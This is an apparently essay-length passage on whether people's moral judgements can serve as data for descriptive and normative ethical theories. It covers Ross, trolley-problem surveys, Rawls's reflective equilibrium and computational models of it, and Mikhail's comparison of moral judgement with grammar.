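# Can Human Moral Judgements Serve as Data for a Predictive Theory of Ethics?

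## Moral judgements, ethical theories and two things a theory might predict

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, a policy or a principle is right, wrong, permitted or better than another. Moral philosophers use such judgements to test general principles. If a principle implies that an act is right but thoughtful people judge it wrong, philosophers count that against the principle. Machine-learning engineers use moral judgements in larger quantities. They train a model on people's ratings of right and wrong, then check whether its output matches people's ratings of new cases. In both practices, a theory or model has to fit people's judgements, much as a theory in physics has to fit measurements.

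W. D. Ross's *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of his book *The Right and the Good* (1930), is a clear example of the philosopher's practice. It argues against the utilitarian view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. On the utilitarian view the promise ought to be broken, but Ross did not believe that people really think so.

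Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens general trust by an amount x, and breaking one weakens it by an amount y, so the true comparison is 1,000 + x against 1,001 − y. Ross answered by supposing that the immediate good of breaking the promise is 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is very small. After subtracting the loss of trust, the total is 1,000 + x + z, which exceeds the good of keeping the promise by z. Ross expected most people to feel that such a small gain does not release anyone from a promise. He based this on his own convictions and a guess about his readers', without running an experiment.

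This way of arguing is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other as standard method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls gave the method its best-known formal statement.

The engineer's procedure uses many more judgements and much less argument. A team writes a large number of short cases, asks people to label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and sets some of the labelled cases aside. It then adjusts a model until the model's outputs match the remaining labels, and scores the model on the cases set aside. A high score means that the model predicts the labels, and no step requires anyone to decide whether the labels are correct.

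### The bystander and the footbridge

Philosophers and psychologists have worked for decades on a family of cases known as the trolley problem. It began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die and five would be saved, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the judge. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would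 be injuring one man to help others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander. The driver has fainted, and a person strolling beside the track can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and onto the one. Throwing the switch kills one person, while doing nothing only lets five die. Thomson judged that the bystander may throw the switch. Because of this single verdict about an imaginary case, she rejected a principle she had drawn from Foot's account, "Killing one is worse than letting five die".

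In the footbridge case there is no side track. A large man stands on a bridge above the line, and the only way to save the five is to push him in front of the trolley. His body will stop it, but he will die. The usual summary of people's verdicts is that turning the trolley is permissible but pushing the man is not. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, takes this summary as the statement of the whole problem.

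Survey results are less clear-cut. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put the bystander and footbridge cases to some 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website on the ethics of self-driving cars. They added a loop case, also discussed by Thomson, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the one man on it stops the trolley from reaching them. On average across countries, 81 per cent of respondents chose to sacrifice the one in the bystander case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries, though the percentages varied considerably.

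Because the same people answered all three questions, between 30 and 49 per cent of respondents in the average country must have chosen to throw the switch but declined to push. Fewer than half of the people in this sample therefore gave the pair of verdicts that philosophers have set out to explain. One reason for caution is that the website asked what the man in the picture *should* do, while Thomson asked what the bystander *may* do, and a person can think an act permissible without thinking that anyone should do it. The survey best supports the finding that people accept the sacrifice more readily at the switch than on the bridge.

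### Predicting a verdict and justifying it

A descriptive theory predicts or explains what people judge to be right or wrong, while a normative theory is a theory of what is right or wrong, whatever people judge. A descriptive theory might predict that about four in five people will choose to throw the switch, which a count of their answers can refute. A normative theory might imply that the bystander is permitted to throw the switch. Refuting that claim with a count of answers requires a further assumption about how people's answers bear on the truth.

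The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can express either. Awad and colleagues name two features that make the footbridge sacrifice harder to accept: the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the killer has to use personal force on him. The second feature suggests a principle, "It is worse to kill with one's own hands than by working a switch". As a description of people's judgements, this principle does fairly well. Acceptance falls by 21 points between the loop case, where nobody has to touch the victim, and the footbridge case, where somebody has to push him, though the cases differ in other ways, so force may not account for the whole drop. The principle is hard to defend as a guide to conduct, because a murderer who opens a trapdoor with a lever has behaved no better than one who pushes his victim through it.

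The loop case is similar. Thomson noticed that some people feel more discomfort about turning the trolley there than in the plain bystander case. She decided that an extra stretch of track could not make a major moral difference, and that the agent may proceed in spite of the discomfort. She could set the discomfort aside because she wanted to know what the agent may do, but anyone predicting people's answers has to account for the nine-point difference between 81 and 72 per cent.

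A principle can also fail as a prediction while its defenders still believe it is true. Shaver reports that Thomson changed her mind about the bystander and argued in a 2008 paper that turning the trolley is wrong. Her reasons were that few people would turn it onto themselves if they could, and they cannot decently force a stranger to make a sacrifice they would refuse to make. A person who would make the sacrifice still lacks the stranger's consent. If she was right, the principle that killing is worse than letting die covers both the bystander and the footbridge, and no puzzle remains. But most people disagree with her about the switch, as she knew, so the principle predicts their judgements badly.

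Shaver thinks, on moral grounds, that Thomson was mistaken. He argues that someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives ought still to blacken another person's toenail to save them. A person's own unwillingness therefore does not settle what he may do to others. Shaver also considers a more careful version of her principle, and one of his objections is that people are more confident that the trolley may be turned than they are of the principle. This objection has the same form as Thomson's 1985 argument, and it counts against the principle only if confidence in a verdict is some evidence that the verdict is true.

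### Data, evidence and two kinds of error

Data are the recorded items that a theory has to fit. An observation is a finding obtained by looking or measuring. A finding E is evidence for a claim H if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false, or P(E | H) > P(E | not-H). When a woman answers "wrong" to the footbridge question, her answer is an observation and part of the psychologist's data. It is evidence that she thinks pushing is wrong, because she would be less likely to give that answer if she thought otherwise. Whether it is also evidence that pushing *is* wrong depends on whether people would be less likely to give that answer if pushing were permissible.

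Ross believed that moral convictions could serve this second purpose. In the classic statement of the idea, he called the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" the data of ethics, and gave them the role that the evidence of the senses has in a natural science. He thought that some of these convictions must be rejected, as illusions of the senses are, but only when they conflict with other convictions that stand up better to reflection, and not merely because they conflict with a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) contrasts him with Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who thought it part of the philosopher's task to correct common-sense morality as well as to put it in order.

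Ross also saw a limit to his comparison. He wrote that it would be a mistake to found a natural science on what educated people think about its subject before they have studied it, since their opinions interpret sense-experience and often misinterpret it. Scientists can set those opinions aside and examine the experience itself. In ethics, Ross held, people have no more direct access to what is right than by thinking about it. He therefore considered their convictions indispensable, but the lack of more direct access also makes those convictions difficult to check.

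Random errors in data, or noise, average out as the data accumulate, but systematic errors push many judgements the same way and remain however many are collected. If n people answer independently and a share p of the population would say yes, chance alone will typically put the survey's figure out by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For an evenly divided question, that is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 respondents, the smallest national sample that Awad and colleagues accepted, and about 0.35 points with 20,000. But their respondents were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men. If such men are more willing than their compatriots to push the man off the bridge, adding another million similar volunteers would make the figure more precise but leave it too high. Thomson's remark that everybody she had asked would let the tram driver turn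 is open to both kinds of error, because a philosopher can ask only a few people and they are probably rather alike.

Even if someone removed all these errors about what people think and knew exactly what every adult on earth judges about the footbridge, those judgements could still be mistaken, and in the same direction. Ross allowed for something like this when he suggested, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, that some of people's strongest repulsions may be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes. Asking more people who have inherited the same repulsion would not reveal the mistake. Moral philosophers have no equivalent of the census that pollsters can use to check for a skewed sample.

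### What would make a moral claim true

How serious this difficulty is depends partly on what makes a moral claim true, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that moral facts are independent of anybody's opinion. Ross, quoted in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* (Schwind, 2017), thought the moral order was as much a part of the nature of the universe as the structure expressed in the axioms of geometry. On this view, judgements are something like instrument readings, and somebody has to show that the instrument responds to the facts. Others hold that a moral claim is true if an idealised procedure would lead to it, such as agreement among people choosing under fair conditions, or the approval of a fully informed and impartial observer. Actual judgements then matter to the extent that they indicate the procedure's result, and the judgements of hurried or biased people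 may indicate it badly. Still others tie moral truth to the standards of a community or a single person. The gap is narrowest there, because an accurate description of a community's standards would settle what is right by those standards, although a careless answer to a questionnaire can still misreport them.

The question has two parts. The first is whether moral judgements can serve as data for a descriptive theory. The obstacles here are those of any study of people: whom to ask, how to word the questions, and whether people would give the same answers a week later. The second is what must be added before the same judgements can support a normative theory. Schwind argues that a view like Ross's needs both the descriptive and the normative project. Considered convictions cannot ground moral rules without an account of why they deserve trust, and a theory built on the convictions of mature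 people is empty without knowledge of what those people actually believe. He denies that this infers facts about right and wrong from facts about opinion alone, because the argument has a second premise. People judge, under certain conditions, that an act is wrong; judgements made under those conditions tend to be true; so the act is probably wrong. A good enough survey can establish the first premise, but the second needs a separate defence.

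## Reflective equilibrium and the filtering of judgements

Anyone who argues from people's moral convictions to a moral truth has to say which convictions count and under what conditions people must have formed them. John Rawls gave an early and detailed answer in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding whose interests should give way when interests conflict. He thought scientific claims are objective because inductive logic provides a reliable way to weigh them against evidence, and that moral claims would be objective if there were a comparable way to weigh them. His procedure first selects suitable people, then selects some of their judgements, and finally looks for principles.

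### Competent judges and considered judgements

Rawls called the suitable people competent moral judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. They look for reasons on each side, are willing to reconsider their opinions, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can also imagine what each competing interest means to the person who has it. Rawls deliberately left the judges' moral opinions out of the definition. If judges had to accept a principle to count as competent, they would agree with it by definition, so their agreement would not support it.

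Even competent people sometimes judge badly, so Rawls put further conditions on the judgements themselves. The judge must not risk punishment for the verdict or stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably of an everyday kind, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned. The judge must feel certain of the verdict. The verdict must be stable, meaning that competent judges have generally decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. It must also be intuitive, which for Rawls means that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. The judge may still think at length about the facts, and may apply a common-sense rule such as "promises ought to be kept".

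Rawls excluded judgements made by consciously applying a principle, because using them to test that principle would be circular. Suppose a convinced utilitarian decides every case by adding up the welfare on each side. Her verdicts will match the utilitarian principle, but they are no evidence for it, since she would have reached the same verdicts if the principle were false. Rawls relied on introspection to detect such cases, which is a weak check because a person can absorb a principle so thoroughly that she no longer notices herself applying it.

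Some of these conditions are stricter than later practice. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, so verdicts about imaginary trolleys would not have counted. The stability condition would remove any case that divided competent judges as evenly as the footbridge divided visitors to the Moral Machine. Rawls defended this condition by saying that it seems unreasonable to have confidence in a verdict that competent people dispute. His principles therefore have to come from the easier cases, and only later can they be used to resolve the hard ones.

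### Principles that reproduce the verdicts

Rawls next looked for what he called an explication of the selected judgements. This is a set of principles that any competent person could apply, intelligently and consistently, to reach in each case the same verdict the judges had reached without them. An explication would be equally good whether the judges' verdicts came from upbringing, emotion or insight into moral facts, because it is not a hypothesis about how they reached them. It fails only if it contradicts a considered judgement or yields no verdict where the judges gave one. Rawls also wanted as few principles as possible, since nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case.

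Besides a good fit, Rawls gave three reasons for accepting a set of principles. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after free discussion. The principles should settle questions that have long puzzled people, such as the justification of punishment, much as a good scientific theory should predict facts nobody has yet observed. Finally, when a principle and a verdict conflict, people should sometimes find on reflection that the verdict was wrong. In Rawls's example, people often condemn somebody for a characteristic that no choice of his could have changed. When someone points out that this breaks the rule against such blame, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

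Rawls illustrated the procedure with seven principles of justice and the case of the Inquisition. Under one principle, nobody may deny one person's claim for the sake of another's without evidence, by ordinary inductive standards, that the two claims will interfere with each other. The Inquisition held that heretics increased the number of the damned but had no such evidence, so by that principle its proceedings were unjust. Under the same principles, an institution that repressed every belief held without evidence would also be unjust, because holding such a belief need not affect anyone else's interests. The case is a modest test of the principles, since few of Rawls's readers would have defended the Inquisition.

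### Goodman's rules of inference and Rawls's later texts

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to explain how people justify rules of inference. On Goodman's account, people defend an inference by showing that it follows a good rule, and defend a rule by showing that it yields inferences they accept. When the two clash, they change one or the other. For example, someone might accept the inference "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained." The same rule would allow "If Anna is in Paris, she is in France; she is in France; so she is in Paris", which nobody accepts. The person therefore gives up the rule, and with it the inference about the rain. Goodman published his account in 1955, but Rawls had already allowed a rule to correct a verdict in 1951,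 as his example of blame shows.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and put this mutual adjustment at its centre. He also shortened the filter. Considered judgements are now those a person makes when she is able to decide correctly, wants to, and is in suitable circumstances. Hesitant judgements do not qualify, nor do those made in fear or distress or with something to gain. She looks for principles that would yield the remaining judgements. When principles and judgements conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible to her, and she continues until they agree. The result can change again, because the judgements are only what Rawls calls "provisional fixed points" (quoted in Eggleston's *Practical Equilibrium*, 2010).

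"The Independence of Moral Theory", a 1974 lecture, allowed considered judgements at every level of generality, from verdicts on particular situations to first principles. In 1951 the judges had supplied verdicts on cases, which were then used to test the principles. After 1974 a person's conviction that nobody may use another person merely as a tool, for example, could itself be one of the judgements a theory has to fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a judgement differs from a principle in that it expresses the person's own moral outlook, while a principle is a candidate for representing that outlook.

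### Which judgements to admit

T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher who defends reflective equilibrium, distinguishes two uses of it. According to Eggleston, the descriptive use aims to describe accurately the moral view a person or group holds, and the deliberative use aims to work out what to believe. Scanlon thinks the deliberative use is primary. A filter on judgements that suits one use may undermine the other.

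This is clearest with the rule that discards hesitant judgements. Joseph Raz objected that if the aim is to describe somebody's moral capacity, leaving out some of the judgements that capacity produces is self-defeating. He is surely right about the descriptive use, because a psychologist who wants to predict people's answers has to predict the hesitant ones too.

Knight (2006) argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that the rule is also bad for deliberation. Suppose principles P and Q each imply verdicts on the same ten cases. A person holds all ten of P's verdicts with little confidence. She holds one of Q's with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If she follows the rule and discards whatever she is unsure of, Q fits her one remaining judgement and P fits none, although P does better in nine of the ten cases. Knight allows that the one firm conviction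 might still outweigh the rest, but he argues that she should do the weighing herself, with all the judgements in front of her.

Scanlon defends the confidence rule on practical grounds, arguing that nobody can account for everything and that confident judgements are a reasonable place to start. But giving hesitant judgements a low weight would serve the same purpose without discarding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a far-right man who still feels a faint appeal in equality and liberty. The rule would remove his hesitant judgements in favour of those values, which might have led him to change his mind.

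Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have the opposite worry, that the filter admits too much. Somebody might judge, calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, that morality requires killing people at random. This judgement would pass Rawls's conditions, so they propose to admit only judgements that the person is justified in holding. Defenders of the method reply that this proposal presupposes some of what reflection is supposed to test, because sorting justified judgements from unjustified ones requires a theory of justification and, in the random killing example, some moral views as well.

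This reply does not apply to a modest version of the proposal. Knight, for instance, excludes judgements that rest on faulty logic or factual error, and people already reject judgements on those grounds in everyday argument. But the random killer may have made neither mistake. Only the arguments he meets later could then change his mind, and they may not. Whether considered judgements deserve any initial credence is a separate dispute.

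### Narrow and wide equilibrium

How many arguments a person considers depends on which version of reflective equilibrium she seeks. In a narrow equilibrium, she adjusts her initial judgements and finds principles that fit them. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels both preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about matters such as psychology, economics or personal identity. Knight quotes Michael DePaul, another writer on the method, who argues that it would be irrational to keep a moral theory on the grounds that it fits all one's moral beliefs after discovering that it conflicts with non-moral beliefs one finds more compelling. Ideally, a person seeking wide equilibrium would examine every plausible set of principles and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do so, and he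 settled for comparing his own theory of justice with a few familiar rivals.

Background theories add support to a moral principle only if they rest on something other than the judgements that already support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Maria, who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. To support it further, she argues that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these two background theories imply her principle. But if her only reason for denying responsibility is her original conviction, she has counted that conviction twice, and the principle is no better supported than before. If she had reached her view of responsibility by thinking about causation and free will, the principle would have gained some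 support.

Daniels's independence constraint rules out this double counting by requiring that the judgements supporting the background theories differ, at least to some degree, from those supporting the principles. D. W. Haslett objects that the constraint encourages people to hold back some of their judgements at the narrow stage and use them later as fresh support. Knight replies that a judgement bearing on the principle must be included at the narrow stage, and the constraint then bars it from being used again. DePaul considers the constraint unnecessary, because a person who invented background beliefs to suit her moral judgements would not be following the method at all. This argument covers deliberate cheating, but Maria could easily count her conviction twice without noticing.

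### When the theory overturns the data

Rawls's 1971 book permits more than small repairs to the data. "Moral philosophy is Socratic", he wrote, in a passage that Eggleston quotes from the first edition. Once a person sees the principles behind her judgements, she may want to change the judgements, even if the principles fit them perfectly. Ordinary data-fitting has no equivalent step. A curve that passes through every point gives nobody a reason to move the points, and an engineer who relabelled the test cases to agree with a model's output would ruin the test.

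Scientists sometimes discard observations because they conflict with a theory. A chemist whose thermometer shows pure water boiling at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level will distrust the reading. She can then confirm her suspicion with a separate test, by putting the thermometer in melting ice or borrowing another one. In 1951 Rawls similarly hoped to find that a rejected verdict came from a factual mistake or a narrow bias, but he called this desirable, not essential. Without such a finding, the only ground for rejecting the verdict is that it seems less credible, on reflection, than the principle. A psychologist cannot use that ground, and still has to explain rejected verdicts, such as the discomfort over the loop case that Thomson set aside.

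Philosophers also disagree about how far the revisions should go. DePaul calls a version of the method conservative if people revise judgements only to remove conflicts, guided by how committed they were to each judgement at the start. He prefers a radical version, in which they may revise whatever reflection suggests, even where there was no conflict. Knight agrees, because the conservative version seems to assume that people begin with as much moral truth as they will ever have. He thinks experiences as well as arguments can prompt revisions, as when a white middle-class man watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. A person's starting judgements might therefore determine where she ends on the conservative version, but not on the radical one. DePaul remarked that a machine could perhaps carry out the conservative version.

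### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote a program that does something close to this. The model starts from a fixed list of sentences, together with their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, and C₀ stands for the commitments she began with. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the list, called its principles. The content of the theory is everything that follows from them. Each combination of commitments and theory receives a score:

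Z = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

The three weights α are not negative and add up to 1. Each measure has the form 1 − x², where x depends on the measure:

- For account, A, which measures how well the theory fits the current commitments, x is a number of penalty points divided by the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each implication of the theory that the person has not accepted costs 0.3.
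- For systematicity, S, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle scores 1.
- For faithfulness, F, x is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences.

The program first keeps the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest score. It then keeps that theory fixed and finds the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. It always stops eventually, because every change raises the score and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. The final combination may not have the highest possible score, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination a full equilibrium when it has the highest possible score and its theory implies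 all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences. Three are verdicts that the judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that the bystander may turn the trolley, and that nobody may push the man off the footbridge. The fourth is the general principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It implies the verdicts about the judge and the footbridge but contradicts the verdict about the bystander. A person who starts with the three verdicts has two main options. She can adopt the principle and reverse her verdict on the bystander, much as Thomson did in 2008, or she can keep all three verdicts and reject the principle. If she keeps them, they have to serve as their own principles, because no single sentence on the list implies all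 three.

Reversing one verdict out of four sentences gives a faithfulness of 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. Using three principles for a content of four sentences gives a systematicity of 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. All other measures are 1. The last two columns of the table give the total score for two sets of weights, each listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score at 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
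|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle, reverse the bystander verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Keep the three verdicts, reject the principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

Freivogel gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights, the principle overturns the verdict. If most of the weight on systematicity moves to faithfulness, the verdict stands and the principle is rejected. With account held at 0.55, the outcome switches when the weight on systematicity is 0.09, even though the person's verdicts and the arguments stay the same.

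Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, the weights vary with the subject, or each person chooses her own. They also point out that some old objections to the method, such as Richard Brandt's that it is too conservative, have no definite answer until the weights are fixed. One limit of the model is that it represents narrow equilibrium most directly. Another is that it treats all commitments as equally firm, so it cannot be used to settle the dispute about hesitant judgements without an extra set of weights.

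### Is there only one equilibrium?

Fixing the weights does not always produce a single answer. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the person begins with five commitments. A simple principle and its rival each cover three of them, with one in common. Two combinations tie for the highest score, and the program picks between them at random. The program can also fail to reach the highest score. From 500 random sets of starting commitments, it reached a best-scoring combination 95 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of those were full equilibria. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

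Freivogel ran the program on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. He found that the results were not unique but that the process increased agreement. To see whether a person could end up with any view at all, he also took 30 sets of arguments and ran the program from each of the 2,186 possible starting points. He concluded that the method supports pluralism, but not a relativism in which anything goes. However, the simulated people who started from different commitments still shared the same arguments and weights. Most opponents in ethics have less in common, so the increase in agreement may make the method look more effective than it is.

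Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) reports a less encouraging result from a different model. Simulated people start with a rule and meet cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a person can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the rule, or loosen how closely cases must fit it. The model guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. People could diverge even when they shared intuitions, starting rules and ways of handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities that do agree do so partly because their members talk to one another.

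These figures don't easily generalise to other settings. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the program and found that its behaviour depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to draw a general conclusion about which version performs best.

### Indeterminacy and emptiness

Long before anyone simulated reflective equilibrium, critics objected that it does not yield a unique result. Two people may reach conflicting equilibria, and one person may reach different equilibria at different times or have several available at once. The critics conclude that no one can use the procedure to determine what to believe.

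According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon replies that a person can accept that someone else has followed the method conscientiously without accepting that the other person's conclusions are justified. She should find out where the two lines of reasoning diverged. They may have begun with different judgements, revised them differently, or considered different principles, and she can ask who decided better at each point. If she finds nothing to criticise on either side, she may conclude that the two views are equally justified. Scanlon regards this as pluralism rather than relativism, because judging two views equally well supported is no less objective than judging one better supported. Rawls was content to leave the matter open. In 1974 he described the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

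Scanlon's advice works well when one of the two people has made a mistake. It is less useful when they differ only in how much they value a simple theory, as in the trolley example, and it cannot help when they differ only because of a random choice between tied options. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of opinion must then say that at least one of two contradictory equilibria is false, however carefully someone reached it. This is not a problem for that view if justified beliefs can be false, as they can in science, but it means that reaching an equilibrium is not enough to show that its principles are true.

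The other complaint is that the method is empty. Peter Singer argued that people's reluctance to push the man off the footbridge is an evolved emotional response with no moral significance, and that such judgements should therefore not have the central role that reflective equilibrium gives them. Defenders replied that a person seeking wide equilibrium can include Singer's argument among her background theories and revise her judgements accordingly. Singer thought that a method able to accommodate such objections was "close to vacuous". Raz similarly thought that reflective equilibrium only leads back to the usual philosophical arguments and is not a method at all.

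Scanlon concedes that the charge is largely correct, but he says the method excludes two positions. One is that some class of judgements or principles is justified on another basis before reflection begins. Ross held such a view, and in a passage that Eggleston quotes, he described the main moral convictions of ordinary people as "knowledge from the start". The other is that some class of considered judgements should be left out from the beginning, as when a philosopher dismisses every intuition that conflicts with his theory.

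Most moral philosophers hold neither position, so ruling them out does not settle most of their disputes. How much more the method rules out depends on details that Rawls and Scanlon did not specify, including the weights. Beisbart and colleagues observe that if each person may choose her own weights, an observer can account for many changes of mind by fitting the weights afterwards, and the method gives the person little specific advice.

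## The comparison of moral judgement with grammar

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls compared moral theory with a linguist's description of a speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. Like moral theorists, linguists start from people's judgements and look for principles that would yield them. Linguists have settled views about which judgements to trust and what a theory that fits them describes. If the comparison holds, moral philosophers could borrow some of those views.

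### What linguists do with verdicts on sentences

English speakers shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they never shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Few can explain why. Linguists collect such judgements and propose rules that would produce them. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, by the psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman, suggests that the shortened "is" is too small a sound to stand alone, so another word must follow it.

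A rule of this kind makes predictions about new sentences. This one implies that "I wonder where Joe's today" is fine, since "today" follows the shortened verb, but most speakers reject it. A better rule is that "is" cannot be shortened directly before a gap, a place where the listener has to supply something. In "I wonder where Joe is today", the gap comes right after "is", where "at home" would go in the answer "Joe is at home today". In "than Joe is", the listener supplies "foolish" after "is". The second rule accounts for all these judgements, and the linguist can test it on further sentences.

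Linguists infer rules because no list of approved sentences could be complete. Noam Chomsky, whose work Rawls had in mind, made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had said it before and it means nothing, but English speakers recognise it as well formed. A finite mind that can judge an unlimited number of new sentences must have some procedure for doing so, which linguists call a grammar.

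Chomsky distinguished competence, the unconscious knowledge of a language's rules, from performance, which is what people actually say and how they respond, and which also depends on tiredness, attention and memory. In a related distinction, a sentence is acceptable to a speaker if it sounds all right to her, and grammatical if the rules of her language generate it. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" sounds like nonsense, but it is grammatical. It repeats the construction in "The mouse the cat bit died", and a patient reader can work it out. "The key to the cabinets are missing" is ungrammatical because "key" is singular, but many hurried readers don't notice.

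Linguists therefore observe acceptability and infer grammaticality from it. A linguist who calls a sentence grammatical when speakers reject it needs an independent reason for overruling them. For the mouse sentence, she can point to the limits of short-term memory, which psychologists can measure separately.

### Rawls's section 9 and Mikhail's five problems

Rawls made the comparison in section 9 of his book. He wrote that linguists try to formulate explicit principles that sort sentences as a native speaker does, and that this requires theory well beyond the rules people learn at school. He expected that in ethics, too, familiar precepts such as "keep your promises" would not be enough to describe a person's sense of justice. Considered judgements correspond to an attentive speaker's verdicts on sentences, because Rawls thought moral capacities were likely to be "displayed without distortion"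 in them.

John Mikhail, who trained in both philosophy and law, developed the comparison in a doctoral thesis of 2000 and the book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He distinguishes operative principles, which actually guide a person's judgements, from express principles, which she states when someone asks her to explain herself. Hauser and colleagues illustrate the difference with a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a ball but could not write down the equation for its path. Mikhail also separates five problems that he finds in Rawls's work:

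- Descriptive adequacy: which principles make up a mature person's moral knowledge?
- Explanatory adequacy: how does she acquire them?
- Behavioural adequacy: how does she put them to use?
- Normative adequacy: which moral principles are justified?
- Metaethical adequacy: what does it take to justify a moral principle?

Mikhail's model addresses the descriptive problem. According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, a solution must supply principles that generate every possible intuition and assign a structure to each, not just list people's intuitions. Mikhail expects such principles to exist because he adapts the argument about sentences. He reasons that people can judge an unlimited variety of new acts with finite minds, so they must have something like a moral grammar.

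### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposed that ordinary people are intuitive lawyers who tacitly know two legal rules, and that these rules explain a very large class of trolley cases. The first rule forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The second, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent does not directly intend that act and intends only its good effects, if the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and if no morally better option is available.

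To apply these rules, the model has to redescribe a trolley story about a man, a train and a switch in terms of batteries, intentions and side effects. In a review of *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Phelan traces this conversion in two cases, one in which Ian can push a large man off a footbridge and one in which Hank is a bystander beside a switch.

| Step | Ian on the footbridge | Hank at the switch |
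|---|---|---|
| Put the events in order | Ian touches the man and throws him off the bridge; the train hits him; the five survive | Hank throws the switch; the train turns and hits one man; the five survive |
| Trace causes and effects | Each event leads to the next, ending with the survival of the five | Turning the train has two separate effects, the one man's death and the survival of the five |
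| Mark effects as good or bad | Saving the five is good, harming the man is bad | Saving the five is good, harming the man is bad |
| Infer the agent's intention | Ian aims at the good effect | Hank aims at the good effect |
| Classify the acts | Three batteries, all of them means to saving the five | A battery and a homicide, both side effects; throwing the switch and turning the train are neutral means |
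| Apply the rules | Forbidden as intentional battery | Permitted by double effect |

The stories seldom state the agent's intentions, so the model includes a presumption of innocence. Under this presumption, the agent counts as a person of good will, who pursues good and avoids evil, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Most people condemn Ian and excuse Hank, as the model predicts.

Phelan finds a weakness in how the model handles knowledge. In its provisional definition, a person knowingly brings about a second act by means of a first if the two acts differ, the first comes earlier, and the second results from it. By this definition, a small boy who breaks a window the first time he hits a ball has broken it knowingly. Mikhail avoids this result by assuming that every agent in his stories knows the effects the story stipulates.

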